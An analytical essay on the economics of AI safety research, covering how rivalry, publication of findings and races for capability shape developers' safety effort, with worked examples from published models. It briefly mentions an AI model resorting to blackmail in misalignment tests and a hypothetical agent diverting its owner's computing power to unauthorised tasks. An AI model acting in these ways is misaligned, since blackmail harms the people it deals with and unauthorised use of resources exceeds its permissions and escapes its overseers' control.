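A developer that hires safety researchers after reading a rival's paper may want to use the paper or to keep up with the rival. The network models leave out the second motive because their players don't compete for customers. AI developers do, so a developer can lose sales when a rival uses its findings to make a safer product.

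### The cost of helping a competitor

Suppose that in the four-developer example, a developer loses 0.1 in business to each of its three rivals for every unit of effort whose results it publishes, because customers who would have paid extra for its safer model now find the others just as safe. Each unit then costs the developer 1 to produce and 0.3 in lost business, so the developers stop where 1/√*E* = 1.3, and total effort falls from 1 to about 0.59.

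Ordinary free-riding also reduced total effort, but each developer still had a full unit of findings to use. When developers compete and have to publish whatever they find, each has only 0.59 units. A developer that needs more findings can get them only by doing work that also helps its competitors.

The number of developers now matters too. Without rivalry, the total stays at 1 however many of them share findings. If every extra rival takes another 0.1, eleven developers produce a quarter of a unit between them. (That probably exaggerates the effect, since each rival would take less business in a more crowded market.)

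If all four developers keep their findings secret, safety effort recovers, because nobody loses business by doing safety work, and each does a full unit of it. But each can use only its own unit, so all four do the work to produce the same findings.

| Arrangement | Total effort | Findings each can use | Developers' joint welfare | Joint welfare with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publish, no rivalry | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
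| All publish, with rivalry | 0.59 | 0.59 | 5.56 | 11.7 |
| All keep their findings secret | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Joint welfare excludes the business that one developer loses, because another gains it. The last column again assumes that the public benefits as much as the developers do.

The developers are better off if everyone publishes, as long as each rival takes less than about 0.29 per unit. If we also count the public, the limit drops to about 0.09, so secrecy is slightly better at 0.1. This result counts against the view that openness always improves safety, but it depends on the developers doing the extra work once they can hide it.

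If each of the four developers decided for itself, all of them would choose secrecy, because a developer that publishes a unit loses 0.3 and gets nothing back, whatever the others do. Each would then net 1, although they would average about 1.39 if all four published.

A laboratory that sells nothing is in a different position. If one of the four developers has no commercial rivals, publishing costs it nothing, so it wants a total of 1. It does the whole unit, and the other three free-ride on it, even if they keep their own work secret. So who does the work depends on the competition network as well as the observation network. (The laboratory must also be able to afford a full unit and value safety as much as the others do, which a small nonprofit may not.)

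### Research between competitors

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies whose research lowers production costs. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two companies that sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, then how much to produce. One unit of research lowers a company's own cost per item by 1 and its rival's by the spillover rate δ. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount done.

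Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two companies' research. The amount that the first company sells then rises and falls with

(2 − δ) × *x*₁ + (2δ − 1) × *x*₂

The rival's research, *x*₂, lowers the first company's costs, but it also lowers the rival's own costs, which makes the rival a tougher competitor. On balance, the research hurts the first company when δ is below 0.5 and helps it when δ is above 0.5.

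Now let the two companies set their research budgets together but go on competing for customers. Each budget then reflects the effect on the other company. If δ is below 0.5, they cut research, because it mainly takes business from the partner. If δ is above 0.5, they do more. The table gives one worked case. (The most that any customer would pay is 16 above the initial cost per item, each extra item sold lowers the price by 1, and research of *x* costs 2*x*².)

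| Spillover rate δ | Research by each company, deciding alone | Research by each company, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.29 |

Even the larger amounts of research are below what would be best for companies and customers together. Because of an inverted inequality, the 1988 article suggested that full collusion brings research closest to that best level when spillovers are small. The correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), shows that with small spillovers, research is closest to that level when companies don't cooperate at all.

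This theory is about production costs, but a safety finding can affect profits in much the same way, by lowering what a developer expects to lose from accidents. If so, the benefit of a joint safety budget depends on what it funds. Developers that jointly fund a test any of them can run should do more of that work than they would separately, but if they jointly set their spending on defences for their own products, they might agree to spend less. The 1990 correction notes that general research tends to spill over more than applied development, which fits this distinction.

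Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001), in *R&D Networks*, extended the problem to networks in which companies form research links in pairs while still competing. Each company can use all the results of the companies it is linked to, and none from the others. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, generalised this model to companies of unequal ability. Their equations give the following results for four identical companies, if the most any customer would pay is 46 above the initial cost per item and research of *x* again costs 2*x*².

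| Links per company | Research by each company | Fall in each company's cost per item | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 68 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 90 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 101 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 98 |

When every company is linked to every other, each does a quarter of the research it would do alone, and its production costs are the same as they would be without any sharing. Research also stopped early in the four-developer example, where developers already had enough findings. These companies stop because a discovery that lowers their competitors' costs as much as their own wins them no customers.

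The companies do best when each has two partners, which leaves each with one competitor that can't use its results. But they may not stay in that arrangement. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez found that under strong rivalry the complete network, where every company partners with every other, is stable, even though the companies as a group would do better with fewer links.

The result changes when companies don't compete. In a working paper, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) found that companies selling in separate markets do more research as they gain links, and that the complete network is then best. Similarly, *The Effects of Connectivity, Proximity and Market Structure on R&D Networks* reports that effort rises with links in weakly competitive markets and falls when products are close substitutes. More links can increase research because a company with lower costs sells more, so the next cut in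 its costs saves money on more items. The basic public-good model lacks this effect because each further finding is worth less than the one before. AI safety could follow either pattern. If a safer model attracts more users, preventing the next failure protects more business.

Companies of unequal ability have a further reason to be choosy about partners. Heydari and colleagues find that the weaker partner gains more from a link, while the stronger partner does more of the research and pays more for it. If the gap in ability is large enough, the stronger company earns less with the link than without it. In their simulations, companies then split into groups of similar ability and share only within the group. Customers and companies together are better off than if all companies shared with one another, because each company does more research.

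The leading AI developers might likewise share findings with one another and exclude weaker developers. This would be worse for safety than it is for production costs, because when safety depends on the least careful developer, the developers outside the group need the findings most.

### Measuring the two effects

In theory, then, research by one company can help or hurt another. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to measure both effects in data on American companies. They measured how close companies were to one another in technology and in product markets. These two kinds of closeness resemble links in the observation network and the competition network, although closeness in technology shows only that companies could use each other's findings, not that they can see them.

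The two maps let Bloom and colleagues distinguish companies that use similar technology to serve different customers from companies that sell similar products based on different technology. To check that research was causing the effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper or more expensive.

They found that learning outweighs lost business by enough that extra research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. If lost business had been the larger effect, companies might have been doing too much research rather than too little. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) added 15 years of data, up to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to 4.

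In the four-developer example without rivalry, the ratio is also 4, because a unit of effort is worth as much to each of the other three developers as to the one making it. The example is therefore not very different from ordinary corporate research. But these estimates are averages across many industries, and they don't show what happens to a particular company that gives its results to its closest competitors. They are stronger evidence that developers do too little research overall than that any one developer would gain by publishing.

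Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller companies brings lower returns to society, because these companies work more in technological niches. By the same reasoning, a safety finding about the kind of model that most developers build should be more useful to other developers than one about an unusual design.

### Does safety sell?

People who follow AI safety disagree about whether developers lose anything by sharing safety findings. In the example, a developer loses 0.1 to each rival it helps, and they disagree about whether that 0.1 should be a loss or a gain.

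The argument that developers gain by sharing findings is based on how customers react to failure. If a model can't solve a customer's problem, a competitor can easily show that its own model can, and the customer switches. Serious safety failures are rarer, so it is harder to compare developers on them. When one company's chatbot blackmails a client, another company will struggle to prove that its chatbot never would. The client may give up on AI altogether, in which case every developer loses a sale, and after a large enough catastrophe no developer would have any customers.

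Suppose, then, that a developer gains 0.1 for each rival it helps instead of losing 0.1. Its cost per unit of effort falls to 0.7, and total effort rises to about 2.04. That is more than three times the total with a loss of 0.1, but far below 16, the total that would be best for the four developers together. A developer that benefits a little from its rivals' safety still ignores most of what they gain. So if this argument is right, developers will readily share their findings but still do too little safety work.

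The opposing argument is that safety attracts customers. Businesses want models that behave reliably, and a developer with a reputation for safety can charge for it. Publishing a safety method lets competitors offer the same thing. Some evidence for this comes from self-driving cars, where Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that companies keep crash data to themselves partly because safety knowledge gives them a competitive edge. The comparison is imperfect because a company has to demonstrate that its self-driving car is safe before putting it on the road, which makes a lead in safety worth more there than it is to the maker of a chatbot.

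Customers can also judge some kinds of safety quite easily, such as how well a model decides which requests to refuse. Anyone can try the same harmless request on two models and see which one refuses it. A developer that shares its method for this kind of work loses customers, just as it would by sharing any other improvement. But tests for deception or sabotage, which are also part of safety research, have no such obvious effect on what customers see.

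The two arguments apply to different risks, so they conflict less than they seem to. A business choosing a chatbot cares whether it will insult clients or leak their data. The business has much less reason to care which developer adds more to the risk of a global catastrophe, because it bears only a tiny share of that risk, whichever developer it buys from. Some customers might still pay extra to reduce that risk, just as they might choose a supplier because it gives money to climate charities. But a customer who wanted to reduce the risk should be just as pleased with a developer that gave its method to competitors, since that reduces the risk too.

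Developers therefore have commercial reasons both to work on everyday safety and to keep that work to themselves. They lose little by sharing work on catastrophic risks, but customers give them little reason to do it.

The same behaviour can be both a commercial problem and a sign of danger. If an AI agent diverts its owner's computing power to a task that nobody authorised, the owner has to pay for it, and the diversion may be an early sign that the developer could lose control of the system. A developer might withhold a method that prevents this behaviour in order to keep a commercial advantage, and so leave others exposed to the risk of losing control.

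The effect on sales also depends on what kind of finding a developer publishes. A developer can win customers by publishing a test on which its own models do well. Meta's own report, for example, showed Claude doing far better than Muse Spark on Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test. But a developer that reports a failure in its own model can lose customers. Some observers thought the press had punished Anthropic for openly reporting that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. If this is right, competition encourages developers to release tests that their own models pass, and discourages them from reporting failures that rivals could have learned from.

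### When a supplier's customers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models the claim that safety sells. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the supplier's. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training. The supplier's training helps every agency but doesn't fit any of them perfectly, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

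The supplier acts first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much training to add, and finally they compete for customers. Each agency has a target level of safety and follows the best-response rule from the basic model, with the supplier as a neighbour.

Competition raises each agency's target because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, and it ignores what they lose. In Tsoy's equations, if four agencies sell services halfway between unrelated and identical, each values a cut in its own accident costs twice as highly as it would if the whole industry decided together. In that case, if doubling the training data halves the avoidable accident costs, an agency's target is about 41 percent above the level that maximises the industry's profit.

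In the same case, the agencies' target is still about 6 percent below the level that is best for the businesses and their customers together, and this comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Competing businesses exceed that level only if there are enough of them or their services are similar enough. Stronger competition can also reduce safety training, because a business that sells less has less to protect.

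The supplier's incentives are weaker because its training helps all of the agencies, but it earns only the share of the gain that it can negotiate. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as each agency and charges a flat subscription, and the value of its training grows with the square root of the data. As long as the agencies do some training of their own, the supplier does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the shortfall, so their chatbots are just as safe, but each agency pays for work that the supplier could have done once for all of them. If the agencies do no training themselves, any shortfall by the supplier makes the chatbots less safe.

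AI developers are the suppliers in this model, although many also sell directly to the public. Tsoy's main results are for a single supplier, so they don't show what rivalry between developers would do. They also cover only everyday accidents, not catastrophes. Within those limits, they support the idea that competition encourages safety work, but of a kind that nobody else can use. Safety work that would help everyone falls to the supplier, which has too little reason to do it.

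### Letting a rival go first

Developers also learn about safety from what happens when a rival releases a similar product. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Neither knows whether its system is safe. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe and gives the other company evidence about its own. A company whose system turns out to be unsafe withdraws it and pays for some of the harm.

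A company that waits can test its system privately, but the tests miss some dangers. It may also lose customers by waiting, because a company that has already released a safe system keeps more than half of the market when the other one enters.

Developers use similar methods, so the two systems may share the same flaws. Suppose the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. A company with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 1 per period from an unsafe one. If both companies are in the market, they split the gain or loss, equally if they entered together. The paper's formulas then give one company's expected profit.

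| Early entrant's market share | Dangers that private tests catch | The company's choice | Profit if the rival releases now | Profit if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Release now | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 80% | Wait | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | Release now | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | Wait | 0.04 | 0.14 |

If the early entrant gets a 60 percent share, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Each would like to free-ride on its rival's experience, learning from the rival's release without risking its own. Both therefore wait and expect 0.09 each, although they would get 0.10 each if both released now.

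If the early entrant's share is 90 percent, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and expect 0.10 each, although each would get 0.14 if both waited. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call this a race to the bottom and find that it becomes more likely as the early entrant's advantage grows. Greater similarity between the systems can also make it more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies expect to compete later and an early lead is worth more.

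These comparisons count only the companies' profits. If an unsafe system would greatly harm society and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome for everyone is for neither company to release now. The free-riding that costs these companies money may therefore protect the public, unlike free-riding on safety research.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci leave out spending on safety research, and the companies in their model keep their test results private. But the model can be extended to cover sharing those results. Suppose each company tells the other whether its tests found a danger before either releases in the second period. If the tests are independent and each catches 80 percent of dangers, together they catch 96 percent. With the 60 percent share, the profit from both waiting rises from 0.09 to 0.19, nearly twice the profit from both releasing now.

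With the 90 percent share, each company's payoff when both wait rises from 0.14 to 0.20. That is more than the 0.16 a company gets by releasing alone, so neither gains by releasing if it expects the other to wait. But if a company expects the other to release, it does better by releasing, which gets it 0.10 rather than 0.04. Sharing test results doesn't end the race by itself, but the companies can avoid the race if they trust each other to wait and to report honestly. Trusting each other to report honestly may be harder, since a company that has found a danger and given up its own release might be content to watch its rival fail.

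## What happens to shared safety knowledge in a race for capability?

People who speak of a race in AI usually mean one in which the first developer to reach some level of capability takes most of the gains. This is harsher than competition in which a company that comes second with a similar product can still make money. A developer in such a race can use a safety finding to make its systems safer at the same speed, or to go faster at the same risk. The value of sharing findings therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes into speed.

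### Safety traded for a lead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that much later work extends. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

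Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so

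*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e* and takes almost no precautions when its rival is close behind.

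The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest of the three conditions, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. But further disclosure doesn't always make things worse, as the second row shows. When capability matters little and the teams don't much mind losing to one another, it is safer for them to know every team's capabilities than only their own.

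The curse applies to information about capability. In this model, each team takes its own safety precautions, so there are no safety findings to share. The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so none can respond when a rival cuts back.

### More developers in the race

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in most versions of that model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

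A contest simpler than theirs shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of its budget that it spends on safety, and only a safe win is worth anything to it. A lone firm needs to spend almost nothing on speed. Two firms each spend a third of their budgets on it, and four firms each spend 43 percent. The share rises because each firm has more rivals' spending to outweigh, not because any firm has become greedier or less worried about disaster.

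Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety.

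*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) extends this reasoning. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first gains 10 if it works, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each of two players loses 100. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while a player that lets its rival deploy expects −20. Deploying first is better by 8, and would be even if each player's loss were 1,000. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe.

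The effect of the number of developers on danger is not settled. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make the outcome less reckless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

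### Safety as a threshold that rises for everyone

None of these models includes safety knowledge that all developers share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, comes closer, with a single safety threshold that could represent the state of alignment research. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever they do. Danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

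A firm at full speed adds one unit of capability per period, while the threshold rises by *g*, which is between 0 and 1. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. In this example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The example also assumes, for now, that the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives if it hasn't happened yet, is the same at any distance above the threshold.

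Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both move at the same speed as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and there is no danger. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the firms face the hazard. Both therefore prefer racing to pacing if the hazard is below 0.5.

When the hazard is above 0.5, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If a firm leads a rival that always races and slows to the speed of the threshold for a moment, it loses capability at a rate of 0.5 and therefore profit at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1. It avoids the hazard during that time, so slowing down against such a rival is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

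| Hazard | In general | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

These are the equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh work out a case in which the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. When the firms are tied, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing about 0.345. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing immediately.

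Greater danger encourages restraint in this model but makes no difference in Tan's. This is because a leading firm here can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival may respond by slowing down too.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. At *g* = 0.9 the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But the effect is weaker if danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold. Racing firms then draw away from a fast-rising threshold so slowly that for a long time they are hardly in danger. Solving the model's equations with a discount rate of 3 gives these limits:

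| Speed of safety progress *g* | Pacing possible if danger per unit of distance is at least | Racing possible if it is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 4 |

For instance, if the danger per unit of distance is 3, racing is an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Better safety research makes restraint possible in more cases, but in this version of the model it can't rule out a race.

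### When developers can hide their progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts to race too, the first firm has a lead it can keep.

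If the hazard is below the lower limit, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the delay. Above the upper limit, they can sustain it however long the delay. Between the limits, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay. With constant danger and the same numbers as before, that maximum is about 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Those delays are about 5, 20 and 55 percent of the average time before a disaster would strike firms above the threshold.

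Seeing rivals' capabilities helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it usually does harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong's teams make one choice and can't change it, so seeing a close rival only makes a team cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, and a firm that expects a quick response has less to gain by racing ahead. Real developers can also change course, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that model assumes that developers see a rival speeding up and respond as the equilibrium requires. If they mostly learn that they are behind, Armstrong's model may be the better guide.

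### The price of a month's delay

Gan estimates how large a fall in total hazard would make a laboratory accept a one-month delay in reaching an AI that outperforms the best human experts. He calls this the hurdle. In his main case, three laboratories each devote half their computing power to capability research and reach such an AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way.

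If a single rule fixed the same research share for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept a month's delay for a hazard cut of 0.25 percentage points, because the delay lowers their joint payoff only by discounting later profits. When the laboratories compete, they require a cut of 8.3 points to accept the same delay.

The first is the hazard externality, the part of the danger added by a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. A catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all three laboratories, so each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The cut in hazard therefore has to be three times as large, 0.75 points instead of 0.25, to make up for the same discounting.

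The second source is competition for the market. A laboratory that arrives a month late loses about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff because a rival is more likely to win. Since the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, the hazard must fall by 7.5 points to make up for that loss.

| Part of the hurdle | Percentage points of hazard per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 |
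| Contest | 7.5 |
| Total (rounded) | 8.3 |

The contest looks overwhelmingly important partly because of how Gan chose his inputs. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that his equations gave that result. The 7.5 is what the contest would have to contribute to explain the assumed speed, and nobody has measured it. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

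They also change a lot with the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 points, about 1 of which comes from the contest.

In the main case, a common rule would cut the risk from 75 to 6 percent. Removing only the contest would cut it to 12 percent, and removing only the hazard externality would cut it to 33 percent. The two make each other worse, so the contest's share of the 69-point fall depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the fall. In the case with lower danger, it accounts for 44 percent, and the hazard externality matters more.

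If the total hazard at a given research share stays the same, adding laboratories raises the hurdle, from 5.0 points with two to 10.6 with four. If each laboratory instead adds its own hazard, each may do less research as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, which go up to five laboratories.

UChicago News reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when a competitor credibly commits to going slower. In Gan's model, the other laboratories slow down only partly. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

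### Safety gains spent on speed

Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at all of Gan's laboratories. If they kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with more safety knowledge, less hazard remains for them to remove by waiting an extra month, so they have less reason to wait. They raise the share of computing power that goes into research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

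| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed doesn't change | Research share after speeding up | Risk after speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% |

Across these cases, the laboratories offset between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Putting more computing power into safety has a similar effect. If every laboratory must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, research rises to its new maximum of 75 percent and risk falls to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, risk would fall to 4 percent.

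Sharing safety findings would be one way to make every laboratory's safety research more productive. Gan doesn't model laboratories using one another's findings, but his figures suggest that if sharing did raise productivity, it would reduce risk, though by less than its direct effect.

Other models are less encouraging. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at little cost and every company learns of it. The companies use the breakthrough to build more capable and riskier systems, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Safety does improve if the companies are already pushing performance as far as is practical, because they have no use for extra room to take risks. A small safety finding may therefore do the most good among developers that care least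 about safety.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues produces both results. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 know nobody's capability, and both receive a finding that halves the chance of disaster at any given level of precaution. Reworking the calculation shows that they then drop all precautions in each of these cases:

| Range of capability μ | Precautions before | Risk before | Risk with the finding, same precautions | Risk with the finding, after teams respond |
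|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 50% |

The careless teams in the top row keep most of the benefit, because they had few precautions left to give up. The careful teams in the bottom row end up in more danger than before. I wouldn't read the bottom row as a forecast. Modeling Cooperation notes that safety improvements can also raise total risk in the model by Trager and colleagues, but only under restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. The size of the offset depends on how much speed a developer gains by accepting a given amount of risk, and nobody has measured that for AI.

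In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowledge that raises the safety threshold faster makes pacing easier to sustain, but knowledge that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, perhaps a better way to contain a misbehaving model, makes pacing harder to sustain. In the example, if such knowledge cuts a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.4, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that had been running no risk start to race.

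### When developers share capability findings

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, which he calls the ideal form of open source. The laboratories would then share one frontier and reach each level of capability together. Speeding up would no longer improve a laboratory's chance of winning, so the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would also disappear. With three laboratories, research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as if all three had done it, so the time it saves and the danger it adds are both a third as large. The laboratory therefore weighs the two as it would under a common rule, and average research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent.

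This result is about capability findings, so it isn't evidence that publishing safety findings slows a race. If laboratories shared only their safety findings, each would still have its own capability frontier and the same reasons to get ahead. Gan also lists ways real publication falls short of his ideal. A delay gives the publisher a head start, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. His paper leaves out that last effect.

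### Copying rivals

In all these models, each developer works out its best choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates players whose conduct spreads through a network when it is successful. Each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and races against each of its neighbours in turn. Unsafe players develop faster but may lose all their gains in a disaster.

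In a short race for a large prize, suppose unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. The players would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads when everyone competes with everyone. Arranging the players on a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, barely changes this. Unsafe conduct is much less common in networks where a few players have very many links and most have few, and rarer still if a player's neighbours also tend to be linked to one another.

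The links in these simulations carry competition and influence but no safety findings, so they resemble the competition network more than the observation network. Uneven links might also matter among AI developers, since a prominent company's conduct may influence many smaller ones. But the simulations had at least 100 players, and a handful of leading developers can't form that kind of network.

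In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever got further won 100 points, which the pair split if they tied. A winner's chance of losing everything rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

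The researchers had announced in advance that they expected fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses the safe option, one unsafe choice is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players are always safe.

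The opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. When a participant had just chosen safe development and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move was unsafe than if it was safe. In this respect, unsafe choices were complements. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

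The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this association was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also gave players who were behind an extra reason to choose unsafe development. Only those who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose could take the higher payments at no risk.

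This experiment had no hazard externality, because no participant could endanger anyone else, and there were no safety findings to share. Still, it suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the size of the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. It reports that the models' policies were more extreme than people's.

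### Free-riding inside a race

The race models leave out what is central to the public-good models, a developer's choice to do less safety research because it can use a rival's. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed at which safety advances, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes into safety.

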